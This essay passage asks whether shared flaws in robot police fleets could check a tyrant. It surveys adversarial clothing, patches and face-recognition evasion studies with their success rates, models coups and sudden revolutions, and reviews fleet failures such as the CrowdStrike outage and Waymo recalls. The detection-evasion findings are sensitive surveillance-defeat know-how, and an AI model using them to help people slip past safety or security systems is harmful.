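A coat that hides its wearer in most frames may still fail to get them past a robot unseen, because the robot checks many frames. Suppose the coat works in 80 per cent of frames and the robot checks three frames a second. If the frames were independent, the chance of staying hidden for ten seconds would be 0.8³⁰, or about 0.1 per cent. They are not independent, because pose and light often stay the same over many frames, so the real chance lies somewhere between 0.1 and 80 per cent. The chance also depends on whether the robot reacts to a single detection or waits for several in a row.

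### The cardboard patch of 2019

In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) made the first well-known pattern for defeating person detectors. They optimised a patch about 40 centimetres wide against YOLOv2, a detector from the fast YOLO family. The patch cut recall from 100 to 26 per cent, whereas a patch of random noise cut it only to 87 per cent. Average precision fell from 100 to 25.5 per cent, according to a comparison of methods by MohajerAnsari and colleagues. The starting figure is 100 per cent by definition, not because the detector was perfect, since Thys and colleagues treated its own boxes on the unaltered pictures as the correct answers.

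These results came from patches pasted into digital pictures. The team also filmed people holding a printed patch and found that it worked quite well when held in the right position, but did not publish a success rate. The patch worked poorly against Faster R-CNN, a detector with a different design.

The patch did no better than random camouflage against the newer YOLOv5 detector. In *AdvTiles*, Wang, Long and colleagues (2026) tested both digitally from many angles. The patch hid people in 12.6 per cent of cases, and random camouflage hid them in 12.8 per cent.

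Physical tests of this kind of patch are also less impressive than the demonstration videos. In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) displayed several patches on a screen in front of life-size cardboard figures, at distances of 2 to 9 metres. The effect tended to fade with distance but varied erratically. When they physically tested the patches on detectors they had not optimised against, they wrote that the results "were not good enough to be reported".

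### Clothing since 2025

Whole garments work better than patches because they cover more of the body and can be seen from more angles. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) printed a shirt and trousers that hid two wearers from the detector Faster R-CNN in 96 per cent of frames. The wearers were turning in a circle about 4 metres from the camera.

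Camouflage designed by Wang and colleagues hid a digital figure from YOLOv5 in 97.5 per cent of cases. In a separate digital test of distance, its success rate fell from 96 per cent at 3 metres to 61 per cent at 9 metres. Random camouflage succeeded in 32 per cent of cases at 9 metres because small figures are harder to detect, so the design accounts for only about half of the success at that range. Real clothes made with the camouflage worked in more than 90 per cent of cases at most angles.

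Heat cameras are a harder target, since printed colours do not show up in a heat image. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, hid insulating pieces inside an ordinary-looking coat. Eight volunteers wore it 3, 5 and 7 metres from the camera, and it hid them from the thermal version of YOLOv9 in 80 per cent of frames indoors and 77 per cent outdoors. With the same pieces in random places, the figures were 27 and 23 per cent, so most of the effect comes from the computed layout and not from the insulation. The coat had clear limits:

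- success dropped quickly beyond 8 metres;
- crossing the arms lowered it from 81 to 61 per cent;
- above about 30°C the insulation was nearly as warm as the body, and the pattern faded.

Adversarial clothing usually works less well in physical tests than in digital ones. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (Zhu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes another design from the same laboratory, which targets systems that combine ordinary and heat cameras. It succeeded in 99.6 per cent of digital cases but 71.0 per cent of physical ones, which involved five volunteers at 2 to 15 metres. The detectors missed people in ordinary clothes in 9 to 20 per cent of cases.

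Some physical tests are weak evidence of how well a patch would work on a street. Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, made patches with eight detectors and tried them on all eight. In the digital tests, mean average precision fell below 45 per cent for every pairing. But they measured physical success only at 0.5 to 1.5 metres, and did not report how many volunteers took part. A patrolling robot would normally have seen a person long before they came that close.

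### Transfer to unseen detectors

The thermal coat gives the clearest physical evidence on transfer. Zhu and colleagues designed one version to defeat YOLOv9 alone and another to defeat three detectors together, then tested both on detectors they had not used in the design. The table shows physical success rates for six of these detectors.

| Unseen detector | Coat designed against one detector | Coat designed against three |
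|---|---|---|
| DINO | 19% | 57% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 31% | 60% |
| Mask R-CNN | 39% | 68% |
| YOLOv11 | 42% | 63% |
| YOLOv7 | 46% | 65% |
| YOLOv8 | 50% | 68% |

The improvement is large, but these detectors are related to the three that the second coat was designed to fool, which were YOLOv9, Faster R-CNN and Deformable DETR. Mask R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN extend Faster R-CNN, and DINO belongs to the same family as Deformable DETR. A regime's private detector might have less in common with the public ones, although many companies build on public designs.

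Digital results for unseen detectors are generally higher. The clothing designed to defeat combined cameras scored 76 to 99 per cent on four unseen systems. A camouflage that Wang and colleagues optimised against YOLOv8 scored 76 per cent on YOLOv5, 63 per cent on YOLO26 and 97 per cent on FCOS, a detector outside the YOLO family.

Patches for cars show a similar but weaker effect. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) optimised a patch against two detectors, and it lowered a third detector's mean average precision to 32 per cent. But random noise of the same size lowered it to 56 per cent, and they reported their physical results only as pictures.

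### Retraining and extra sensors

The owner of a detector can defend it by retraining it on altered pictures, a method called adversarial training. The clothes that hid people from the ordinary Faster R-CNN in 96 per cent of frames hid them from a retrained version in only 5 per cent. Zhang and colleagues then designed a new set of clothes to fool the ordinary detector and two defended versions at once. The new set hid people from the retrained detector in 65 per cent of frames and did at least as well against eight other defences.

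Designers can therefore answer retraining with a new pattern, but the regime has the advantage because it can send new weights to every robot in one update, while its opponents have to print, sew and distribute new clothes.

Retraining a detector can also bring little improvement. When Zhu and colleagues trained their thermal detector on altered pictures, the coat's success rate in digital tests fell only from 86 to 75 per cent. Raising the share of altered pictures above a tenth lowered the detector's precision on ordinary people by more than 10 per cent. A regime that retrained heavily to detect a few protesters in such coats could make its machines worse at detecting everyone else.

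Sensor fusion, which combines several kinds of sensor, also makes it harder to design a pattern that defeats machine vision. Patterns that Zhu and colleagues optimised against a single combined detector had a digital success rate of 1 per cent or less against separate detectors for visible light and heat. One pattern optimised against all the arrangements together had a success rate of 96 per cent against the separate pair. Fusion therefore protects best when the pattern's designer doesn't know how the system combines its sensors.

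Depth sensors measure a body's shape and gait recognition identifies people by how they walk, and a flat print changes neither. Researchers have fooled the laser depth sensors on cars with specially shaped objects, but a protester would have to wear or carry such an object. None of these clothing studies tested depth or gait sensing. A gait system that uses an ordinary camera must first find the person in the picture, so clothing that defeats its detector might also defeat the whole system.

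### Face recognition

Detecting a person and identifying one are separate tasks. A face recogniser turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers and searches a database for a similar one. Clothing that hides a body from a person detector may leave the face readable to a face recogniser.

Make-up can stop a face recognition system from detecting a face. The artist Adam Harvey's CV Dazzle project, begun in 2010, used bold make-up and hairstyles to break up the features that a common face detector of the time relied on. Modern detectors learn different features, so the original designs don't protect against them.

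Accessories can alter the list of numbers instead. According to Thys and colleagues, Mahmood Sharif and colleagues printed patterned spectacle frames that fooled face recognition, and optimised them over many pictures so that they would work in different poses. Some of the frames made the system identify the wearer as another person, whom a police state might then arrest.

A third approach is to alter photos before posting them online. Tools such as Fawkes and LowKey make changes that people barely notice. A facial recognition system trained on the altered photos learns the wrong features for a person's face, so it later fails to recognise that person in an unaltered picture from the street.

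Evani Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argued in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021) that altering photos to mislead facial recognition gives users a false sense of security. A user alters a photo once, but after someone has copied it, the alteration must fool every recogniser ever trained on it. The recogniser's owner can wait for a better model, or run the public alteration tool on other photos and train a model to ignore its changes. Both methods defeated the protection in the researchers' tests. The user cannot respond by improving the alteration, because the old photos are already in the database.

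People who make adversarial clothes can at least change them when the detector changes. A government can also get around altered photos more simply, by photographing people for identity cards instead of using the pictures they post.

### A hidden wearer and a working force

An adversarial pattern might help a courier pass a checkpoint, but it does not disable or capture the force, and the machines would go on arresting everyone else. Such patterns therefore add little to the argument that shared flaws make a regime easier to stop.

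Such clothing can also attract attention. Most printed designs are conspicuous, and a guard watching the robot's video would easily see the wearer. A human observer may mistake a civilian in camouflage for a fighter. The thermal coat looks ordinary to people, so it also does nothing against an ordinary camera.

A state could ban such clothes, as Hong Kong's government banned face coverings at public gatherings during the protests of October 2019. Enforcing the ban by machine may be difficult at first. Two of the defences that Zhang and colleagues tried look for suspicious patterns, and neither affected how well the clothes worked. But both were designed to find patches, and a regime could train a new model on photographs of the clothes.

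Being invisible to a heavy machine is dangerous. Bagley and colleagues warn that a self-driving vehicle could fail to detect a pedestrian with such a patch. If a police robot used the same detector to find suspects and avoid collisions, it might run over a protester who hid from it.

### When one design could protect a crowd

A coat that fools one robot will fool every other robot running the same model, but in a mixed force it has to fool every model on patrol. The thermal coat designed against YOLOv9 alone succeeded in about 80 per cent of frames against that detector but only 19 per cent against DINO. If robots running both models watched the same street, the coat would hide its wearer from both in at most 19 per cent of frames. The version designed against three detectors would raise that limit to 57 per cent, so designing a coat against several detectors removes part of the protection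 a regime gets from using different models.

Even in the best case, the robots would detect a crowd. If 1,000 people wore coats that worked 80 per cent of the time, a robot with all of them in view would detect about 200 in any frame. The coats might stop it from counting the crowd or following one person through it, which could still matter to the people it would otherwise have followed.

In principle, a single banner could hide more people from a detector than a thousand patterned coats. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) describes a patch that made a detector miss every object in an image, wherever the patch was placed. It lowered the detector's mean average precision from 65.70 to 0.02 per cent, but only in digital images.

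The crowd's advantage would probably be brief, because wearing a design in public gives the regime thousands of pictures for retraining its software. A design would be most useful if protesters kept it secret until one planned day. Even then, the regime's engineers might have prepared for it, since armed forces already take part in this research. Members of China's Academy of Military Science helped develop AdvTiles, and the US Air Force's research office funded the tests with cardboard figures.

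### Patterns that make a machine see a threat

Altering what a machine sees can also make it detect things that are not there. When Thys and colleagues tried to suppress the label "person", the detector classified one of their patches as a teddy bear. Zhu and colleagues' paper on the thermal coat cites other researchers' 3D-printed turtle, which an image classifier labelled a rifle. When Wang and colleagues repeated one older pattern across a whole outfit, the detector drew so many boxes around nonexistent people that fewer than one box in ten contained a real person.

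An armed robot might act on these errors, whereas an unarmed camera would only record them. A protester who wore a home-made pattern could not know in advance how the regime's model would classify it. The turtle's makers chose the label "rifle" on purpose, which suggests that a provocateur could hand out shirts, or put up posters, that made bystanders look armed. If all the robots in a square ran the same model, checking one robot's classification of a shirt against another's would probably repeat the error.

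## Whether disabling a force would bring down a regime

Disabling a ruler's machines can bring down the regime only if several conditions are met. Enough machines must stop, and they must stay disabled long enough to matter. People must learn of the shutdown, and opponents must act together before the machines are repaired. The regime must also have no other force to send against those opponents. Only the first two conditions depend mainly on the software.

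### How the conditions combine

Suppose that the first three conditions each have a 50 per cent chance of holding and the last two a 30 per cent chance. If they are independent, the chance that all five hold is:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 ≈ 1.1 per cent

These numbers are invented, and a sceptic could make the result almost as small as they liked by adding more conditions. The conditions also affect each other. For example, a flaw serious enough to stop the whole force may take longer to repair. A long outage on every street is hard to hide, and people who caused it on purpose may have allies waiting. The table shows how much these effects could matter.

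| Condition | Chance if independent | Chance if the conditions above it hold |
|---|---|---|
| Enough machines stop | 50% | 50% |
| They stay stopped | 50% | 70% |
| People learn of it | 50% | 90% |
| Opponents act together | 30% | 60% |
| The regime has no other force | 30% | 40% |
| All five | 1.1% | 7.6% |

Other factors make the regime's fall less likely. A regime that loses its machines may shut down the internet, as Iran's government did a few hours into the bombing of 2026, which would make it harder for opponents to organise. A long outage also gives the ruler time to bring soldiers back from the border.

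The chance of collapse also depends on how stable the regime already is. Suppose that half of such regimes are brittle and half are solid, and that each of the last two conditions has a 55 per cent chance of holding in a brittle regime but only 5 per cent in a solid one. Each condition still has an average chance of 30 per cent, but both now hold in about 15 per cent of cases instead of 9. The overall chance rises from 1.1 to 1.9 per cent, and almost all of that chance comes from the brittle regimes, so an outage would have the most effect where the ruler was already in trouble.

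### Outages and defections

There is no evidence on what happens when a robot police force stops working, but a good deal on what happens when human forces stop obeying. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) compared 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006, most of which aimed to overthrow a regime, end a foreign occupation or win independence. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and violent ones 26 per cent.

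They recorded a defection only when there were "large-scale, systematic breakdowns in the execution of a regime's orders". Such defections occurred in about 52 per cent of the successful nonviolent campaigns and 32 per cent of the successful violent ones. Among nonviolent campaigns, defections multiplied the odds of success over failure by about 46, which would raise a 20 per cent chance of success to 92 per cent if partial successes are ignored. The effect on violent campaigns was not statistically significant.

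The figure of 46 is imprecise because it comes from only 94 campaigns. *Why Civil Resistance Works*, E-International Relations' review of Chenoweth and Stephan's later book on the subject, gives a smaller effect, with defections raising the probability of success by 60 per cent. Cause and effect are also uncertain. Soldiers may defect because they see that a campaign is winning, and Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledge that their data, which omit the order of events, cannot settle this.

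A robot outage would fit their wording for a defection, since the regime's orders would go unexecuted on a large scale, but it need not change anyone's loyalty. In Democracy Paradox's *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), the political scientist Singh points out that the uprisings in the Philippines, Tunisia and Egypt were both mass protests and coups. Such protests succeed partly because soldiers refuse to fire on the crowd and the army is willing to remove the leader. Disabled robots would not fire on the crowd, but they also could not remove the leader.

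The other major difference is that the owner of a broken fleet can restart it, perhaps as quickly as Aeroflot restored its flights after the 2025 attack. The owner will then fix the flaw, which makes a second outage less likely. Defections tend to encourage more defections, because each unit that changes sides makes it safer for the next to follow. A defecting unit may also bring weapons with it. A ruler can arrest or shoot defectors, but that does not make the remaining soldiers trustworthy again.

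An outage has a clear advantage over defection because it can happen when human enforcers would have obeyed. Soldiers have carried out many massacres without defecting. But security forces did not defect en masse in nearly half of the successful nonviolent campaigns. Stephan and Chenoweth suggest that civilians and officials may have shifted their loyalty instead, as in many of the revolutions of 1989. A regime with robot police would still need those civilians and officials until it had replaced them too.

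### Sudden revolutions

A brief outage might set off open opposition that continues after the outage ends. The economist Timur Kuran, in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), explains how a government that almost everyone secretly dislikes can look secure until shortly before it falls. People hide their opposition while the opposition looks weak, which he calls "preference falsification".

In Kuran's model each person has a private preference x, between 0 (the government's programme) and 1 (the opposition's), and expects a share S of society to support the opposition openly. The person compares two values:

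- supporting the government: f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)
- supporting the opposition: F(S) + N(x)

Here f and F are the social rewards for publicly taking each side, and N is the satisfaction of being honest. The reward for taking a side grows with the size of that side. As S rises, people with milder objections to the government find it worthwhile to switch, and each switch raises S further.

Suppose ten neighbours dislike the government. One protests regardless of what the others do. Two more will each join once they see two protesters, another needs three, the next four, and so on up to nine. The one protester stays alone, because nobody else is willing to be second. If the patrol robot stops working and one of those two becomes willing to join a single protester, there are two people in the street, then three, and soon all ten, though nobody's opinion of the government has changed. But if the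 fourth neighbour had needed to see five protesters instead of three, the same outage would have brought out only three people. Since people hide their preferences, neither the ruler nor the hackers could know beforehand which would happen.

Kuran's evidence is that three revolutions took people by surprise. In a speech in Switzerland early in 1917, Lenin predicted that his generation would die before revolution came to Russia, but it began within weeks. The CIA described Iran as an island of stability in a study 16 months before the monarchy ended. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the Iranian revolution from exile, privately told associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would put down the unrest.

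This is good evidence that well-informed people can misjudge how stable a regime is. It is weaker evidence that a small shock can topple one, because Kuran studied only revolutions that nobody had expected, which left out hated regimes that survived similar shocks. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) uses computer simulations to test whether Kuran's model can explain why sudden collapses are possible but rare.

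In a state with robot police, an outage could reveal hidden opposition among citizens and officials, but two features of an automated force would weaken the effect. First, people who expect the machines to restart tomorrow also expect to be punished tomorrow, especially if cameras are still recording who is in the street. Second, machines have no hidden opinions, so an outage could not reveal opposition within the force itself. In 1917, by contrast, observers thought a revolution was impossible without the army's cooperation, and the army seemed loyal to the tsar until the soldiers in Petrograd mutinied.

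### Coups as coordination

A ruler can also fall to a much smaller group. In *Seizing power*, Singh studied 471 coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. Singh calls a coup a coordination game because soldiers try to end up on the winning side. According to Good Authority's review of the book, *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*, plotters succeed by convincing the military that almost all of its members already support them and that any resistance is minor.

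The Soviet coup of August 1991 shows how this can defeat the stronger side. In *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, Orbach (2017) recounts from Singh's book that the plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters. Yeltsin's side spread the message that the plotters had no support and that their troops were deserting. The plotters became almost sure that their soldiers would disobey, called off the attack on parliament, and lost. Plotters with reliable robots would not have had this doubt. They might begin to doubt the robots if they heard that someone had hacked them, but they could test that by giving the machines a harmless order.

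A citywide outage would have a similar effect without a broadcast, because everyone could see the motionless machines and would know that others could see them too. But officers trying to judge which side would win would learn only that the ruler had lost a weapon, not who was taking over or whether the machines would be working again by evening. Opponents would still have to announce a plausible new government.

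In Turkey in 2016, plotters seized a major television station and announced that they had won. President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's phone, and angry crowds surrounded the tanks. Orbach uses the case to argue that one broadcast can no longer settle a coup and that civilians matter more than Singh allowed. He also objects that seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana, and that beliefs about who deserves to rule can override the wish to join the winners. In the 1936 coup attempt in Tokyo, some undecided officers were leaning towards the rebels until the emperor ordered the army to put the coup down. A ruler who could still speak to the country during an outage might likewise keep officials united until the machines worked again.

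### A few hours and a few battalions

The check argument is therefore strongest when insiders are ready before the machines stop. In the past coups that Forethought mentions, a few battalions were enough because other units did not intervene, and an outage would keep the robots from intervening. A rebellious unit of 500 soldiers would have no chance against a ruler protected by 10,000 robots, but if the robots stopped for six hours, it would have to defeat only the palace guard.

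The outage could then be short, because the machines only have to stay disabled until other officials accept the new government. If the plotters also seize the command account and the engineers who can restart the fleet, repairs help them instead of the old ruler.

The odds are better as well. Suppose that there is a 50 per cent chance that enough machines near the capital stop, a 90 per cent chance that they stay stopped for six hours, a 60 per cent chance that the insiders act together and a 50 per cent chance that no other force arrives in time. The chance of success is then:

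0.5 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 13.5 per cent

These numbers are also invented. They apply only if the plotters know when the outage will come, so the plotters must have caused it or be working with whoever did.

About half of the coup attempts during the Cold War succeeded. Capozza (2026) argues in *When Coups Win* that this rate is a poor measure of how weak the regimes were, because plotters wait until their chances justify the risk of being hanged. If so, machines prone to sudden failure might lead to more attempts without raising the success rate. In Capozza's theoretical model, a coup's chances depend on weapons, command and closeness to the centre of power, and crowds alone do not improve them. An outage would shift the balance of weapons towards people who already have command and are close to the centre of power.

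Singh says on Democracy Paradox that coups rarely succeed in firmly established autocracies or in richer countries, and are most common in poor states with weak institutions and a history of coups. A government that could build and maintain a robot police force would probably be among the richer and better organised ones, and its security agencies might well catch the insiders before they acted.

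### Whether fear would restrain a ruler

Shared flaws could check tyranny without a successful attack if fear of one made rulers behave better. Roff suggested in an essay for Duck of Minerva that a ruler with autonomous weapons need not fear dissatisfied enforcers. Such a ruler might fear a sudden outage instead.

But a risk restrains a ruler only if bad behaviour increases it. Suppose a ruler values staying in power at 100 points and crushing a protest at 5. With human police, a massacre might raise the yearly chance of losing power from 1 to 10 per cent. The expected loss of 9 points exceeds the 5 gained, so the ruler does better to hold back. With robots, the chance that someone exploits a shared flaw might be 3 per cent a year whatever the ruler does. This ruler is less secure than a restrained ruler with human police, but has no reason to hold back, because a massacre doesn't increase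 the risk.

In practice a massacre would probably raise the chance somewhat, because it might persuade an engineer to help the opposition or a foreign state to use an exploit it had been saving. If the chance rose from 3 to 5 per cent, the ruler would lose 2 percentage points, still less than the 5 gained. The result depends on how much the regime's conduct affects attackers' decisions, which nobody has measured.

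Opponents also have trouble making a threat to disable the force believable. A general who is losing patience can tell the ruler, but hackers who stop one robot to prove they could stop them all give the engineers a chance to find the flaw. A ruler who hears only vague threats may ignore them or arrest anyone who could carry them out.

Fear of an attack on the robots might be more useful in persuading a ruler not to rely on machines alone. A ruler who kept a large human police force in reserve would again depend on people who could refuse orders, even if nobody ever attacked the robots. How much that would protect the public depends on whom the ruler chose for the reserve.

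### Rival forces

Rulers have long experience of guarding against their own armies. Quinlivan (1999), in *Coup-Proofing*, examined how Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria did it, and found five common elements:

- giving the most sensitive posts to people with family, ethnic or religious ties to the ruler;
- building a second armed force alongside the regular army;
- running several security agencies that watch the army and each other;
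- encouraging professional skill in the regular army;
- finding the money for all of this.

According to Quinlivan, the second force has to be large and loyal enough to fight any rebels near the places that matter most to the regime, but it does not have to be able to win a civil war. It should also take its orders through a separate chain of command. Saudi Arabia stationed its National Guard between the capital and the regular army. Iraq sent its Republican Guard brigade to the front in 1980, but returned one unit to Baghdad to protect the government.

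The method seems to have worked against coups. Syria had 15 successful coups between 1949 and 1970, but Hafez al-Assad, who took power in the last one, was still president when Quinlivan wrote. However, three regimes that survived are a small sample that favours the method. Quinlivan also argues that Iraq and Syria could not use their full military strength because they used so much of it to protect their leaders. The Assad family never lost power to a coup, but in December 2024 rebels took Damascus less than two weeks after starting an offensive, as much of the army deserted.

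A ruler with robots could guard against a shared flaw by buying a second fleet with its own software, signing keys, update channel and command system. If both fleets ran the same firmware, a flaw in it could disable both. Complete separation is difficult because even rival suppliers often use the same chips and cryptography. But the second fleet could be small if it only had to guard the palace, the broadcasters and the depots where engineers would restart the first fleet.

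A human guard force would be safer still from software flaws, but its size would limit what it could control. Quinlivan gives about 2 police officers per 1,000 people as enough for an orderly population, and up to 20 members of the security forces per 1,000 where they must keep order by force, as in Northern Ireland during the conflict. A capital of one million people in revolt might therefore require 20,000 security personnel. A ruler who had kept only 2,000 guards could hold the main buildings but not the whole city, and would have to wait for the robots to be repaired.

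Trusted guards may also be scarce. Saddam Hussein's tribe made up about 0.1 per cent of Iraq's population, so he had to rely on other groups. Robots would ease this shortage because a tiny loyal group could run the whole fleet, but the shortage would return during an outage.

### Reprisals and new rulers

If an attack failed to remove the ruler, the machines would return to service with recordings of everyone who had celebrated. Violence against unarmed people can backfire by turning a regime's supporters, the wider public and foreign governments against it. Stephan and Chenoweth found that among campaigns that faced a violent crackdown, nonviolent ones were more than six times as likely to succeed fully as violent ones. But this effect depends partly on soldiers and officials refusing to obey, which repaired robots would not do.

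Outrage abroad can still matter, but it works slowly. In 1991 Indonesian troops killed more than 200 people at a funeral procession in East Timor, and a British filmmaker recorded it. The footage helped turn world opinion against Indonesia, but the Timorese did not get a vote on independence until 1999, and Indonesian-backed militias then devastated the territory in revenge.

Precise surveillance could also make reprisals more effective. In Capozza's model, selective terror protects a regime, but indiscriminate terror topples it because people who expect to be purged whatever they do have a reason to strike early. A regime that could identify each participant from its robots' cameras could punish only them, though an angry ruler might punish others too.

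If the attack succeeded, civilians would depend on whoever took over. Singh says on Democracy Paradox that many democratic transitions have followed coups, but that coup leaders, who usually promise a quick return to elections, often find reasons to stay. Countries that have had one coup are more likely to have another. In Burkina Faso, officers overthrew the president in January 2022, and other officers overthrew the coup's leader eight months later.

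A popular uprising may also produce a repressive government. Kuran argues that revolutionary governments turn to repression because their leaders remember how quickly support for the old regime crumbled and fear that the same could happen to them. Their targets include people who risked their lives for the revolution. Leaders who had come to power through a software flaw would have good reason to repair it before anyone else used it, and would then have a working robot force. The robots would obey whoever held the keys, even if soldiers who had joined the uprising refused the new government's orders.

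## When a whole fleet fails by accident

A robot force could harm civilians without anyone hacking it, and several large fleets of unarmed machines have already failed by accident. In the largest of these failures, the machines stopped working. The argument that shared flaws endanger civilians depends on machines that keep working but do the wrong thing, and there are fewer examples of that.

### The CrowdStrike outage

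CrowdStrike, an American security company, makes a program that watches computers for signs of an attack. The company regularly sends every copy new rules for detecting attacks, so customers don't have to install a new version each time. On 19 July 2024, one of these updates crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks around the world.

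CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a version of the program released in February, which introduced a new type of rule. The definition of that type listed 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. This did no harm at first because the early rules accepted any value for the 21st input, so the program never read it. One of the rules sent on 19 July required a specific value. When the program tried to read the 21st input, it read memory beyond the end of the list and crashed. Windows crashed too, because the program ran in the kernel, the core of the operating system.

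CrowdStrike had several chances to catch the mismatch:

- The tool that builds the program did not compare the number of inputs in the definition with the number in the code.
- The 12 automated test cases all accepted any value for the 21st input.
- Engineers ran a stress test when they introduced the rule type, but did not repeat it for each new rule.
- The tool that checked new rules before release relied on the mistaken definition, so it expected 21 inputs and approved the file.
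- The program did not check the length of the list before reading from it.

These checks were less independent than they looked. The test cases all missed the same input, and the rule checker inherited the error it should have found. Several earlier rules of the same type had also worked on customers' computers, which made the new ones seem safe.

CrowdStrike sent the file to all the computers at once and withdrew it after 78 minutes. It has since changed how it releases such files. Withdrawing the file did not help computers that had already crashed, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. About 99 per cent of the usual number were back online by 29 July, ten days later. If police robots received their rules in the same way, a regime could lose most of them within an hour or so and spend days getting them back.

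According to CrowdStrike, the flaw did not let anyone write to memory at will, so it gave an attacker no obvious way to control the computers.

### Robotaxis that stopped

Robotaxis are closer to police robots than office computers are, because they move among the public. On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. and later said that nobody was hurt, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). In a video cited in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026), a traffic officer said that at least 100 cars had stopped. Passengers could open the doors, but some were afraid to step into heavy traffic, and local media reported that some stayed inside for nearly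 two hours.

The police blamed a "system failure" while the investigation was still under way. That vague term could mean a fault in the cars' software, in Baidu's cloud service or in the connection between them. By the end of April, Chinese authorities had suspended new robotaxi licences and barred companies from adding cars to their fleets, as Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) reported.

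The cause of a similar stoppage in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 is much clearer. A power cut affected nearly a third of the city and many traffic lights went dark, according to *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), an account by the American robotaxi company Waymo. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but they sent so many requests that a backlog built up. The waiting cars added to the traffic jams, the company conceded in a statement quoted in eWEEK's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps*. Waymo then directed the fleet to pull over and park, and brought the cars back to their depots in waves, Smart Cities Dive reported.

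No part of any car had broken, and each request for help was reasonable, but all the cars relied on the same staff. Suppose 50 people can each answer one request a minute, and a blackout raises requests from 10 to 200 a minute. The queue then grows by 150 a minute, so after ten minutes 1,500 requests are waiting and a new one will wait half an hour. If police robots needed human approval to use force, a similar queue could form whenever trouble broke out in many places at once. The robots would be of little use to the regime while they waited, and unsupervised if they went ahead without an answer.

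Stopped machines can also endanger people. Some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others, and Stanford's Center for Internet and Society suggested that such a jam may be hard to clear if the operator treats each car as independent. The blackout also knocked out mobile phone networks, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warned about hundreds of robotaxis frozen in the road after an earthquake, flood or fire.

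### Robotaxis that kept driving

In June 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 cars, nearly its whole fleet, because they could drive at speed through closed freeway construction zones. According to the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that Waymo filed with NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

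At least 13 incidents occurred. The Washington Times (2026) lists one near Phoenix on 11 April, five more there on 19 April, and seven around San Francisco on 18 May. Twelve of the 13 happened on two days. Unrelated faults would rarely cluster like this, but cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake when they meet the same kind of closure.

Waymo restricted freeway driving after the May incidents, and on 16 June it began updating the software to recognise and avoid closed zones, according to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026), an online copy of the recall entry. But its cars entered closed lanes again, eight times between 1 October and 6 November and three times on 9 November, Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. On 10 November a car drove onto the shoulder to try to get past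 police who were holding back traffic.

On 11 November California barred the cars from its freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide and recalled all 4,488 of its cars. By the end of November the company still had no other remedy. None of the autumn incidents in closed lanes caused a collision or an injury.

Waymo's cars have had other faults of the same kind:

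- Some stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its red lights were still flashing, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Most of the violations that the regulator is now investigating happened after Waymo said it had fixed the problem, as Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported.
- On faster roads, cars might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).
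- One car followed a police officer's directions at a junction, but then something briefly blocked the officer and the car had a collision.

Waymo says its cars have 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If so, the fleet is much safer than people on average, but its cars still share the same flaws.

### Central and local triggers

An update triggered the CrowdStrike outage, and a power cut triggered the one in San Francisco. Both triggers reached many machines at once, and the trigger in Wuhan probably did too. A closed lane is a local trigger because it affects only the cars that come to it. Nearly every Waymo car had the flaw, but only cars that came to a closed lane drove into one, which happened 24 times in the reported incidents. An update that made robots quicker to classify people as armed would be a central trigger, reaching every robot at once, and it would make them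 act wrongly. They would all keep patrolling but classify people less accurately.

Such a fault might also be harder to notice and repair. A crashed computer drops off the network, but a monitoring system may not flag a car driving between traffic cones. CrowdStrike withdrew its file after 78 minutes, whereas Waymo imposed its May restriction more than five weeks after the first incident. Correcting a list of 20 inputs is much faster than teaching a car to recognise every kind of road closure.

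Designers often make civilian machines stop in uncertain situations because they treat stopping as the safe choice. A regime might choose differently, because if its robots stopped whenever they lost contact with headquarters, anyone who could jam the radio link could disable them. A ruler who feared this would want robots that kept operating without contact, but some faults that would otherwise have stopped them could then make them harm civilians.

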